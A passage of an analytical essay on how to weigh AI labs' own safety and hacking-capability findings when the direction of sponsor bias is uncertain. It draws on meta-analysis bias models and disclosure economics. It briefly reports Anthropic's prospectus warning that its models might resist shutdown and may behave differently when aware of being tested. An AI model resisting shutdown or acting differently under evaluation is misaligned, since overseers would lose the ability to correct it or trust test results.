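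Other gestures require much less sacrifice. In June Anthropic proposed a worldwide system for suspending frontier development, on condition that no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Daily Sabah reported that few people expected anyone to meet that condition soon, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were each releasing new models every four to six weeks. Such an offer is consistent with every theory of the labs' motives. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic gave safety about 6% of the computing power its AI research used in a sample week in July. That share is also consistent with every theory, because labs have commercial reasons to use most of their computing power on capability whichever finding they prefer.

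### Who gave warnings, and when

Frontier labs are nearly always raising money, so almost any warning they issue would coincide with some fundraising. Critics often point out that the companies' warnings grew louder as they prepared to sell shares. The dates do fit, since Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, at about the same time as it proposed a conditional pause. But OpenAI has been calling since 2023 for an international authority that could limit the growth of AI capabilities.

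Alexander (2026) makes a stronger argument, based on timing, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Amodei was already discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of labs to avoid such a race. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. This suggests that Brockman did not see warnings as an obvious way to attract investors.

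Alexander also argues that experts with no stake in the labs are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. People who answer such a survey may worry more than those who ignore it. Other experts made sacrifices for their views. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of deep learning, left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

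This is good evidence that the worry is sincere and that the labs didn't invent it to sell shares. It is much weaker evidence about p, because a sincere belief can be selected, funded and amplified because it is profitable. Many people had opinions about AI in 2013, and investors later put billions behind those who thought the technology would be enormously powerful, some of whom also thought it would be dangerous. Inside a lab, a researcher who honestly believes that a model is frighteningly good at hacking may get more staff and a bigger announcement than a colleague who honestly believes it isn't, without either of them lying or changing their mind. Heres and colleagues likewise saw no sign that the makers of antipsychotics had set out to mislead, yet the sponsor's drug came out ahead 27 times out of 30.

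The survey can also be used like the comparisons of sponsored and independent studies in medicine. If outsiders and lab employees give similar answers, sponsorship probably isn't changing those answers much. But this holds only for the broad question that Grace and colleagues asked, because outsiders have no way of knowing, for example, whether an unreleased model can hack into a bank.

In late 2024, Lovely compared executives' public statements and found that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said AI could cause human extinction. Among the heads of the largest technology companies, only Musk had said so explicitly. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dismissed the idea or played it down. Their companies also sell AI or the means to make it, so if frightening talk sold AI in general, they would have had reason to use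 it too.

This counts against the claim that alarm benefits every company in the industry, but not against the narrower claim that it benefits some. Microsoft earns most of its money from products that nobody fears, so it has a lot to lose from a public panic. A young company that sells almost nothing but frontier models may gain by standing out as the careful one, especially when the bigger companies aren't doing the same.

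Lovely also noticed that some of the people who warned had softened over time. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By 2023, with OpenAI growing fast, he was saying he didn't think humans would go extinct. We would expect this softening if companies profit more from reassurance as they get closer to making money. But in September 2026, with Anthropic weeks from listing, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown and Altman agreed. Commercial pressure can't easily explain both the softening and the reversal, and the summer's hacking incidents gave the labs a reason to be more worried.

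Kokotajlo has charged, contrary to the usual accusation, that the labs' warnings weaken political will. This could happen, for example, if legislators hear a company describe a danger, see that it has a safety team, and conclude that responsible people are dealing with it. If he is right, a lab might welcome vague warnings about the future and still dread a specific test result that a legislator could act on. Readers should then be careful about inferring from a chief executive's speeches which research findings the lab prefers.

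If the labs hope to calm the public in this way, they are failing so far. NDTV Profit reported that two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll in November said AI would do society more harm than good. In a CNBC survey described in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passes rules. Data centres and fear for jobs probably explain much of this opposition, so it doesn't refute Kokotajlo.

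### What Anthropic told investors

A company risks little by what it says in speeches, but under American securities law investors can sue it if its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, misstates or omits a material fact. Anthropic therefore couldn't safely invent a danger or hide one in its prospectus. Before the filing, the commentary site The State of AI observed that Anthropic had discussed existential risk for five years with little consequence, and that its officers and directors would now have to sign their names to what it said.

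In practice, though, investors mostly sue over dangers that a company left out, so the length of Anthropic's risk section is weak evidence. The section runs 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed in June, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

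The wording is more useful. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might "resist shutdown". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported that the company also said it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict. In an earlier draft that Reuters saw, Anthropic said that its models' awareness of being tested "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". This is an admission that the company's own reassuring results may be wrong, which Anthropic would not have volunteered to customers.

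Anthropic said less about extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, had written in September that he put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10%, and that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". If alarm helped sell shares, Anthropic could have based its pitch on statements like these without making anything up. Instead, thezvi concluded that it tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Most of the risk factors end with a warning that the danger could harm the business. Cautious lawyers might have written the pitch this way whatever the incentive, so this lowers p only slightly.

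The warnings did not deter investors. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and they closed at $97.17 on their first day, 19 November 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. It had sought $2 trillion in September, but technology shares had fallen since then, and nobody can know what buyers would have paid without the warnings. Investors' worries included a possible regulatory crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*, so they may tolerate a dangerous technology but still dislike the rules that follow from it.

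OpenAI also filed confidentially in June, but it doesn't plan to list until next year, so readers can't yet compare the two prospectuses.

### Setting p for two claims

This evidence supports different conclusions for different claims. For example, a lab might sponsor one report that a new model can break into computer systems with little human help, and another that the lab's safeguards prevent misuse. Each report reaches investors, customers and legislators at once, so p has to depend on which audiences the lab cares about most.

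| | Hacking ability, OpenAI | Hacking ability, Anthropic | Safeguards work, either lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds of a push towards high risk | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| Likelihood ratio for the lab's conduct | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| New odds | 1 to 1 | 3 to 2 | 1 to 9 |
| p | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The numbers are judgements, and the arithmetic only keeps them consistent. The starting odds that OpenAI prefers a finding of strong hacking ability come from its incentives, since a model that hacks well usually programs well, which investors and customers want. OpenAI's conduct halves those odds. Its European lobbying, its opposition to SB 1047 and Brockman's donations all suggest that its leaders fear new rules, which a frightening hacking result makes more likely. One motive would explain all three, so they count as one piece of evidence. Multiplying a separate ratio for each would overstate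 the evidence.

Anthropic's odds also fall somewhat, but less, because it supports much of the regulation that OpenAI's president has paid to oppose. In June 2026 the US government moved to halt the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). An alarming hacking result can therefore stop Anthropic from launching a model, and the company dropped its pledge to pause rather than risk having to stop.

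For safeguards, the labs' conduct hardly changes the odds. OpenAI's shelved release and Anthropic's admissions to investors suggest that the labs sometimes report bad news about their own controls, but not that either lab wants the news to be bad. Setting p at 0.1 rather than closer to zero allows for the possibility that a lab campaigning for binding rules would like to show that voluntary safeguards aren't enough.

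The hacking estimate is more sensitive to the starting odds than the safeguards estimate. A reader who thinks the incentives on hacking are evenly balanced would start at 1 to 1 and end with a p of about 0.33 for OpenAI and 0.43 for Anthropic. On safeguards, doubling the odds only raises p to 0.18. When OpenAI publishes a prospectus, readers can test the hacking estimate by deciding beforehand what would change it. The estimate should rise if OpenAI presents its models' hacking ability to investors mainly as a strength, and fall if it mentions the ability only as a source of lawsuits and regulation.

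## Discount a published result when the direction of bias is uncertain

A reader needs both p and δ, the size of the bias, to work out how much of a lab's published number to keep. The size of the bias is how far the sponsor's influence moves that number, whatever the direction.

### The model

A reported result is the truth plus bias plus chance error. Chance error comes from the luck of which people, tasks or attempts ended up in the study, and it shrinks as the study gets bigger. Bias is whatever the sponsor's influence added or took away, and a bigger study has just as much of it. In symbols:

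y = θ + b + e

Here y is the reported result, θ is the true value, and e is the chance error, which has mean zero and standard deviation s, the study's standard error. Higher values of y and θ mean more danger. The bias b is +δ with probability p, when the sponsor pushes towards the high-risk finding, and −δ with probability 1 − p, when it pushes towards the low-risk one.

The average bias is each possible bias multiplied by its probability:

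pδ − (1 − p)δ = (2p − 1)δ

The variance of the bias measures how unsure the reader is about it. It is the average of b² minus the square of the average of b. Since b² is δ² whichever way the sponsor pushes, this gives:

δ² − (2p − 1)²δ² = 4p(1 − p)δ²

Suppose a study's bias is +δ with probability p and −δ otherwise. If p is 1, the average bias is δ and the variance is zero, so the reader subtracts δ from the result and is no less certain than before. If p is 0.5, the average bias is zero and the variance is δ², so the reader subtracts nothing but has to treat the study as less precise than it looks. For values in between, the reader makes both adjustments. At p = 0.8, for example, the average bias is 0.6δ and the variance is 0.64δ².

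People who assess medical trials also encounter biases whose direction they can't predict. Cochrane's form for judging a trial, reproduced in *Aula 3 Ferramenta RoB 2.0* (2022), has an optional question about the direction of each bias, and one of the answer options is "Unpredictable".

### One result under different values of p

Suppose a lab reports how much its new model helps people break into computer systems. The reader puts the result on a scale where 0 is what they expected before reading and one unit is the standard deviation of their uncertainty, so their prior has mean 0 and variance 1. The lab reports an effect of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.5, and the reader thinks the lab's influence could have moved the result by 0.5.

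Readers usually combine a prior with a study by weighting each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. If the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, the reader subtracts the average bias from the study's result and divides by 1 + V. V is the study's total variance, which is s² (0.25 here) plus the variance of the bias.

| | Result minus average bias | V | Best estimate | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) |
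|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias ignored | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 / 1.25 = 0.80 | 0.45 |
| p = 1 | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.40 | 0.45 |
| p = 0.8 | 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 | 0.7 / 1.41 = 0.50 | 0.54 |
| p = 0.5 | 1.0 − 0 = 1.0 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 1.0 / 1.50 = 0.67 | 0.58 |
| p = 0 | 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 / 1.25 = 1.20 | 0.45 |

Knowing the direction of the bias halves the estimate at p = 1 and raises it by half at p = 0, but leaves the reader as certain as someone who ignored the bias. At p = 0.5, the study's own figure stays at 1.0, but the best estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.67 because uncertainty about the direction makes the study less precise, so it shifts the reader's prior belief less. The study is still worth reading because it cuts the reader's variance from 1 to 0.33, compared with 0.20 for an unbiased study of the same size.

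The table treats the bias as normally distributed, although the model allows only two values. The exact calculation considers each value separately. The best estimate is 0.40 if the lab pushed the result up and 1.20 if it pushed it down. Because the reader expected something near 0, a result as high as 1.0 is about 2.2 times as likely from a lab that pushed up. That raises p, the probability that the lab pushed up, from 0.5 to 0.69, and the estimate is 0.69 × 0.40 + 0.31 × 1.20, or 0.65. At p = 0.8 the exact answer is 0.48. The approximation is good enough as long as δ is no larger than the standard error, but it gets worse as δ grows beyond that. With δ = 1 and p = 0.5, it gives 0.44, while the exact answer is 0.27.

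Using the values of p suggested earlier for the labs, a reader would take this hacking result to mean 0.67 if it came from OpenAI (p = 0.5) and 0.60 if it came from Anthropic (p = 0.6). That is a small difference, considering how much people argue about the labs' motives. The direction of bias matters more for the claim that safeguards work, because there p is about 0.1. If a lab reports a reassuring result of −1.0, the average bias is −0.4, and the reader should believe about −0.45. If the same lab reports +1.0, meaning that its safeguards are worse than the reader thought, the reader should believe about 1.04.

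### More studies from the same lab

Averaging more studies does not remove a bias they all share. Suppose the lab runs ten such studies and they average 1.0. If the reader ignores bias, the standard error of the average is 0.5 / √10, or 0.16. But if one sponsor influenced all ten in the same way, the variance of the average is 0.025 from chance plus 0.25 from the shared bias, and the standard error is √0.275, or 0.52. A single unbiased study does at least as well, with a standard error of 0.5. In this example, a thousand studies by the lab would give the reader about as much information as one independent study of ordinary size.

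A reader who ignores bias does worse here than with one study. They would estimate the true value at 0.98, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.28. But the true value is probably near 0.5 if the lab pushed its results up by 0.5, or near 1.5 if it pushed them down by the same amount, and the interval excludes both.

Welton, Ades and colleagues (2009), in *Models for potentially biased evidence in meta-analysis using empirically based priors*, worked out the same limit for medical trials with a known flaw in their conduct. They found that the gain in precision from including flawed trials is likely to be low "however numerous or large their size". In Sterne, in *Investigating and dealing with bias in randomised trials and meta-analyses*, a set of slides by one of the co-authors, the model has three sources of uncertainty about bias:

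- It differs from trial to trial within a meta-analysis, which pools trials of the same question. The variance for this is κ².
- The average bias differs from one meta-analysis to another (φ²).
- Nobody knows the overall average exactly (σ²).

With n very large flawed trials, the variance can't fall below κ²/n + φ² + σ², and adding trials shrinks only the first term. Sterne's values, from 250 trials, were 0.25 for κ², 0.06 for φ² and 0.009 for σ². A single very large flawed trial therefore has a standard error of at least 0.56 on the log odds ratio scale, and pooling more of them can't bring it below 0.26.

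This adjustment can change a real analysis a lot. Sterne applied it to a Cochrane review comparing clozapine, an antipsychotic, with older drugs for schizophrenia. In 16 of the 21 trials, the researchers had not adequately hidden which treatment the next patient would get, so they could have steered healthier patients towards one drug. Those 16 trials carried 81% of the weight in an ordinary analysis and 37% after the adjustment.

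Studies with different sponsors can share a bias. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) describes how election polls from rival companies can all miss in the same direction, partly because the pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups of voters. Averaging more polls often can't remove this error. AI labs that use similar tests could share a bias in the same way.

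Adding a study from a second sponsor helps if that sponsor's bias is unrelated to the first's, and helps more if it is opposed. The average of ten studies from ten sponsors, each biased in a random direction, would have a standard error of 0.22. If a closed-model lab and an open-weight developer each ran one study of the same open-weight model, and their biases were equal and opposite, the biases would cancel in the average.

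A single independent study can also help a reader work out which way the lab's results are biased. Suppose the lab's ten studies average 1.0 and an outsider's one study finds 0.5. That gap is about six times as likely if the lab pushed its results up as if it pushed them down, which on its own would raise p, the probability of upward bias, from 0.5 to 0.86. But an independent study with a standard error of 0.5 is imprecise, and Sterne warns that a single meta-analysis usually has too few trials to estimate the effect of a flaw precisely.

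### Where a value for δ could come from

So far δ = 0.5 has been an assumption. Medicine is the best place to look for a measured value, but even there the answer is less settled than the Cochrane review suggests, because the sponsored trials it examined may have differed from the comparison trials in many ways besides funding.

The Commercial Funding in Trials study, or COMFIT, tries to avoid this by comparing trials within the same meta-analysis, which mostly test similar treatments. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues) describes a database of 554 meta-analyses and 4,936 trials. The measure is a ratio of odds ratios. An odds ratio compares the odds of a bad outcome with and without the treatment. The study divides the odds ratio in commercially funded trials by the odds ratio in other trials,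 so a result below 1 means the treatment looks better in the commercially funded trials.

COMFIT's preliminary ratio was 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 0.96. This estimate uses about a fifth of the data, and the researchers stress that it isn't their primary analysis, which they don't appear to have published yet. More than a third of the trials in the database didn't report who funded them.

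Some of the same researchers had already pooled eight earlier studies of this kind, covering 2,725 trials, in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023). The overall ratio was 0.95 (0.85 to 1.06), which is compatible with no effect. The ratio was 1.06 in studies that considered only whether a company had paid, and 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97) in those that considered whether the company was likely to have influenced the trial. This difference fits the idea that influence matters more than money, but it comes from a subgroup of a small set of studies, and the researchers call for confirmation. A lab that tests its own model clearly has influence over the test.

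On the log scale, a ratio of 0.90 is a bias of about 0.11, and 0.88 is about 0.13. These are much smaller than 0.5. If δ is that small for AI risk research, the labs' motives hardly matter for reading a single study, as the best estimates for the same reported effect of 1.0 show:

| | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| δ = 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| δ = 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

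If one reader is certain the bias is upward and another is certain it is downward, they differ by 1.6 times δ. It is worth asking whether the lab could have moved this number very far before spending time on whether it wants to frighten people.

δ may be larger for AI than the drug figures suggest, because comparing similar trials leaves out much of the influence a sponsor has when it chooses the question and the comparator, as in the meat trials. A lab that tests its own model makes the equivalent choices itself. δ may also vary a lot between studies, because a count of the tasks a model completed leaves less room for influence than a judgement that the model "does not provide significant help".

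Nobody seems to have measured δ for AI risk research, even in the closest work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry-funded AI papers are more influential and increasingly cite each other, but doesn't examine which way their results lean. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) studies research on language technology, but its evidence that funding skews findings comes from medicine and nutrition.

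Copying the drug studies wouldn't work either, because they measure the average difference between sponsored and independent trials, which by the formula above is (2p − 1)δ. For drugs p is close to 1, so the average difference is close to δ. If half of the studies by AI labs leaned towards high risk and half towards low risk, the average difference would be zero however large δ was. Researchers would instead have to check whether the differences between lab results and matched independent ones are more spread out than chance would produce.

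Alternatively, they could record each team's leanings in advance. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, analysed an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams stated their views on immigration policy, then used the same data to test whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. Borjas and Breznau's working paper, *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, reports that the teams produced 1,253 statistical models. Pro-immigration teams estimated more positive effects and anti-immigration teams more negative ones.

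*No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a reply published the same year, argues that the analysis behind this finding was faulty and did not document any bias. The design is still attractive for AI, because several teams with different funders could test the same model with the same access, which would make differences between their results easier to interpret. A lab would have to be willing to give them that access.

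### Judging δ without a measurement

Until someone runs such a study, readers have to judge δ for themselves. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) gives a procedure for this. Assessors imagined that a treatment had no effect, then said what effect a given bias alone might produce. Each assessor marked a range that they thought was twice as likely to contain the answer as not. If they had no idea which way the bias ran, they marked the range evenly around "no effect".

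The equivalent question for an AI study would be what result the lab's influence alone could have produced if the model were exactly as dangerous as the reader expected. Turner and colleagues treat the marked range as the average bias plus or minus one standard deviation. At p = 0.5 the standard deviation of the bias is δ, so a reader who marks a range from −0.5 to +0.5 has chosen δ = 0.5.

Their figures give a sense of how much a bias of unknown direction weakens a trial's evidence. If a trial has ten bad outcomes in each group, and a bias could plausibly make either group's risk look 0.7 times the other's, allowing for that bias widens the standard error by 28%. This is equivalent to the trial having recorded about six outcomes per group instead of ten.

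Turner and colleagues tried the whole procedure on eight studies of anti-D, an injection for pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood that prevents a dangerous immune reaction in later pregnancies. Most of the studies compared treated women with untreated women from earlier years. Four assessors judged every bias in every study. The adjustment moved the combined estimate by only about 10% (from an odds ratio of 0.28 to 0.25) but almost tripled its variance. Anti-D still clearly worked, so the extra uncertainty didn't change the decision.

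Even that probably gave the evidence too much weight. Turner and colleagues assumed that biases in different studies were independent, while admitting that they are likely to be correlated, in which case the studies deserve still less weight. Biases in several studies from one lab are even more likely to be correlated. The judgements are also subjective, and all four assessors had co-written the paper. In *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis*, Rhodes, Turner and colleagues later set out to combine such expert judgements with measurements of bias in past trials, but no such measurements exist for AI risk.

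### Ignoring the bias, dismissing the study, and choosing the direction afterwards

A lab's results still need discounting when a reader can't tell which way the lab leans, because individual studies can be biased even if the average bias is zero. In the example, taking a single study at face value gives an estimate of 0.80 where 0.67 would be right, which is a fairly small error. The error becomes serious when the reader pools many studies from the same lab. In the statisticians' model, ordinary pooling is the special case in which the average bias and all three variances are zero. A reader who just averages a company's results is making that assumption, which hardly anyone would defend for a company testing its own product.

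The opposite mistake is to throw the study out because a lab paid for it, which amounts to assuming that the bias has infinite variance. If the bias is normally distributed around zero, as in Sterne's model, its standard deviation would have to be about 3, or six times the study's standard error, to bring the estimate from 0.80 down to 0.1. A lab might be able to bias a vague overall verdict that much, but this is much less plausible for a count of completed tasks that outsiders can partly check.

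Excluding studies doesn't remove the need for judgement either. Turner and colleagues note that a reviewer who drops some studies usually treats the rest as "perfect", which is a stronger judgement than any they made themselves. The UK's National Institute for Clinical Excellence had based its anti-D guidance mainly on two studies it considered the most relevant. When the assessors adjusted for bias, the results of those two studies changed more than any of the others.

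The case for ignoring biased studies is stronger when good ones are plentiful. Welton and colleagues found that flawed trials add little unless the information from sound trials is limited. Drugs often have plenty of sound trials, but sound evidence on an unreleased AI model is nearly always limited, because the lab may be the only organisation that has tested it, leaving a reader who discards its study with only their prior.

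Choosing the direction of bias after seeing the result is the mistake that causes the most trouble in arguments about AI. A sceptic who dismisses the hacking report as hype sets p to 1 and believes 0.40, while a reader who treats it as an admission against interest sets p to 0 and believes 1.20. These estimates differ by 0.80, which is the entire effect that a reader who ignored bias would have believed.

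The sceptic can do this with every result. If the lab later reports −1.0, a reassuring finding, the sceptic calls it a cover-up and believes −0.40. Whatever the lab publishes, the sceptic ends up with half the estimate an unbiased study would have justified, and never more. A reader who really thought the lab pushed towards high risk would have to treat a reassuring result from it as stronger than it looks, and believe −1.20.

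For this reason, Turner and colleagues say that assessors must not base their judgment of a bias on the size of the effect a study found. They suggest that, ideally, someone else would hide the results until the assessors had finished. A reader of AI reports can do a simpler version of this by writing down p, δ and the sponsor's preferred finding before reading the results.

The result can still change p, as it did when the exact calculation moved it from 0.5 to 0.69. But the calculation makes that change once, by an amount that follows from what the reader had already written down. A reader who puts 0.69 back into the formula as the starting value counts the same evidence twice and gets 0.55 instead of the correct 0.65. The new p carries over to the lab's next study of the same claim, but it shouldn't carry over to the lab's report on a different claim, such as whether its safeguards work.

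## Interpret unpublished and partly published results

Sometimes a lab runs a test and publishes nothing, or publishes a range or a verbal summary instead of the result, so the reader has no exact number to discount. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what a reader should infer in such cases. The answer depends on whether the reader knows which finding the sponsor prefers.

### Silence from a sponsor whose preference is known

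Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman on commission who holds several pieces of data about his product. He can report or conceal each one but can't misreport any, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. A buyer who can tell that something is missing assumes it is very unfavourable, a strategy Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman published a similar argument the same year, and economists call the result unravelling.

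Suppose labs want to look safe, and each lab's test gives a danger score of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely. If labs never published their scores, readers would assume the average, 3. A lab with a 1 or a 2 would then do better by publishing. Readers would realise that the silent labs have a 3, 4 or 5 and assume 4, so a lab with a 3 would publish too. The remaining scores average 4.5, so a lab with a 4 would publish. Only a lab with a 5 has nothing to gain from publishing, so readers can infer its score when it stays silent.

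This holds only if the lab can't lie, publishing costs nothing, readers know that the lab ran the test, and everyone knows that the lab wants a low score.

### Silence when the preference is unknown

Suppose readers know that a lab has tested whether its new model can break into computer systems. The test gives the right answer 80% of the time. The lab publishes every result it likes and withholds half of the results it dislikes.

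If the lab wants the high-risk finding, it withholds only low-risk results. A low-risk model gets a low-risk result 80% of the time, and the lab hides half of those results, so it stays silent 40% of the time. A high-risk model wrongly gets a low-risk result 20% of the time, so the lab stays silent 10% of the time. Silence is therefore four times as likely from a lab with a low-risk model. The ratio is the same whatever fraction of low-risk results the lab hides, because that fraction applies in both cases and cancels.

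If p is 0.5, the reader has to average this with the opposite case, in which the lab withholds high-risk results. The lab then stays silent 25% of the time whether its model is dangerous or not, and the reader learns nothing. For the values of p suggested earlier for the labs, the ratios are:

| Claim and sponsor | p | What silence favours |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability, lab certain to want high risk | 1 | Low risk, 4 to 1 |
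| Hacking ability, Anthropic | 0.6 | Low risk, 1.3 to 1 |
| Hacking ability, OpenAI | 0.5 | Neither |
| Safeguards work, either lab | 0.1 | High risk, 2.8 to 1 |

Uncertainty about a sponsor's motives makes silence harder to interpret than a published number, which is still informative when p is 0.5. If a lab says nothing about a hacking test and a reader can't tell which result it wanted, the reader has no reason to become more or less worried. If it says nothing about a safeguards test, the reader should suspect that the safeguards failed, because the lab presumably wanted them to work.

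The table assumes that labs hide both kinds of unwelcome result equally often, but they may hide evidence of danger more often because they fear lawsuits. If labs that prefer a finding of low risk hid every unwelcome result and labs that prefer a finding of high risk hid only half of theirs, silence at p = 0.5 would favour high risk by 1.5 to 1.

The reader also has to know that the lab ran the test. If there is an even chance that it didn't, the 4 to 1 ratio in the first row falls to about 1.3 to 1, because most silent labs would then have no result to report.

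### Hiding behind a range

Labs can also publish something true but vague. *Manipulative Disclosure* (Mezzetti, 2020) models an expert who knows the true value of something and a decision maker who doesn't. The expert reports a range that must contain the true value, anything from a single point, which reveals everything, to the whole scale, which reveals nothing. The decision maker then chooses an estimate. She wants it to equal the true value, while the expert wants it to equal the true value plus a bias, which can be positive or negative.

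If she knows that the expert's bias is upward, she takes the bottom of any range as the true value, even if she doesn't know how large the bias is. On hearing "between 4 and 8", she assumes 4. An expert who had found 5 would never send that report, because "between 5 and 8" would leave her with a higher estimate. So the bottom is always the true value, however wide the range is.

This method of reading the report fails if she doesn't know which direction the lab wants to push her estimate. Suppose one lab has found a danger of 4, another has found 8, and both want people to believe 6. Both can truthfully report "between 4 and 8". A reader who thinks the two kinds of lab are equally common will settle on 6, as each lab wanted, and be wrong by 2 whichever lab wrote the report.

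Mezzetti proves that when the direction of an expert's bias is uncertain, full disclosure is never an equilibrium (a situation in which neither side could do better by changing its behaviour). Some experts always get exactly the decision they want, and all of them do if the scale has no ends and the possible biases are spread symmetrically around zero. A real scale has ends, which limits manipulation. For example, a lab that prefers the low-risk finding and whose model turns out to be harmless will say so, because no reader could believe the risk is any lower.

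Mezzetti's formulas also show what happens as upward bias becomes more common. In each row below, the possible biases are spread evenly over 8 points:

| Possible biases | Average bias | Reader's average error | Average distance from the estimate the lab wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to +4 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| −3 to +5 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| −2 to +6 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 to +8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The labs in the last row have the largest average bias, but the reader makes no error. A strongly biased lab's report is easy to interpret when everyone knows the direction of the bias, because no lab with the opposite bias could have sent the same report.

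In the second row, labs that want to understate the danger are the minority, and they can move the reader as far as they want. Labs that want to exaggerate it can move her by at most 1 point, even if they want to move her by 5. In *Manipulative Disclosure* (Mezzetti, 2025), the published version of the paper, experts on the less common side likewise always get their ideal decision. So a sponsor gains the most when few people suspect its motive.

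Mezzetti concludes that experts should try to be "poker faced". As a suggestive example, he notes that in 2003 the Bush administration sent Colin Powell, who had a reputation as a moderate, to present the evidence on Iraq's weapons to the UN Security Council, rather than Dick Cheney or Donald Rumsfeld. By the same reasoning, a frontier lab can benefit from the public argument about whether its warnings are hype, because readers can't work out what its vague reports mean while that argument is unsettled. This doesn't show that any lab encourages the argument on purpose.

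Silence can work the same way as a range. Gao (2024), in *Essays on Communication and Signaling*, considers senders who can only publish a result or withhold it. Senders with opposite aims and opposite evidence can both stay silent because readers can't tell them apart. What they hide depends on how much they care about the truth. A lab that wants public opinion to follow the facts but lean its way will publish big news and leave out results that slightly contradict its slant. A lab that wants to create the same impression whatever the facts are will publish minor evidence in its favour and withhold big news. A reader worried about a hidden catastrophic result has much more to fear from the second kind of lab.

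### Making sponsors declare their motives

A rule forcing sponsors to declare their interests would help the reader in Mezzetti's model, but Li and Madarász (2008) found in *When mandatory disclosure hurts* that such a rule can make communication worse. They studied claims that the reader can't check, which economists call cheap talk. In many of their scenarios, both the expert and the reader did better when the expert's bias stayed hidden, partly because the more biased expert could then communicate more precisely.

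The two models reach different conclusions because the expert can make false claims in Li and Madarász's model but not in Mezzetti's. A test score that outsiders can reproduce is closer to Mezzetti's case. A lab's overall judgement that its AI model is acceptably safe is closer to Li and Madarász's, and knowing the lab's motive may help less there than readers expect.

Even when an expert's claims can be checked, declaring his motive can mislead readers if he may not know the truth. In a preliminary paper, *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, Li and Liu (2022) consider an expert who is sometimes uninformed. If readers know that he wants them to believe the danger is high, they take his silence as a sign that it is low. But he may have nothing to report, and then the declaration has pushed their estimate away from the sensible default. Li and Liu find that declaring the bias hurts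 readers when the bias is fairly small and the expert is unlikely to know the truth, and helps them otherwise.

In their model, when the expert's bias is equally likely to run either way, silence leaves the reader's best estimate unchanged, as in the hacking example. But silence should make the reader think a very high or very low danger is less likely, because the expert publishes any result far from what people expected and withholds only those near it. This holds for an expert with a moderate bias, who would rather reveal an extreme truth than let people make a large mistake.

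In *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, Onuchic (2025) reaches a similarly mixed answer for advisers who help sell products. Whether requiring them to reveal their motives brings out more evidence depends on the shape of the buyer's demand. Li and Liu note that experiments on declaring conflicts of interest have also reached different conclusions.

Real readers may also be less suspicious than the readers in these models. *Mind The (Information) Gap* describes six experiments in which consumers failed to distinguish information that marketers had deliberately left out from information missing for other reasons. Even when they noticed that an omission was deliberate, they guessed generously about what was missing. People may read safety reports more carefully than advertisements. If they don't, a lab can benefit from silence even when its motive is obvious, because unravelling only starts once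 readers assume the worst about what is missing.

### Where AI labs differ from the experts in the models

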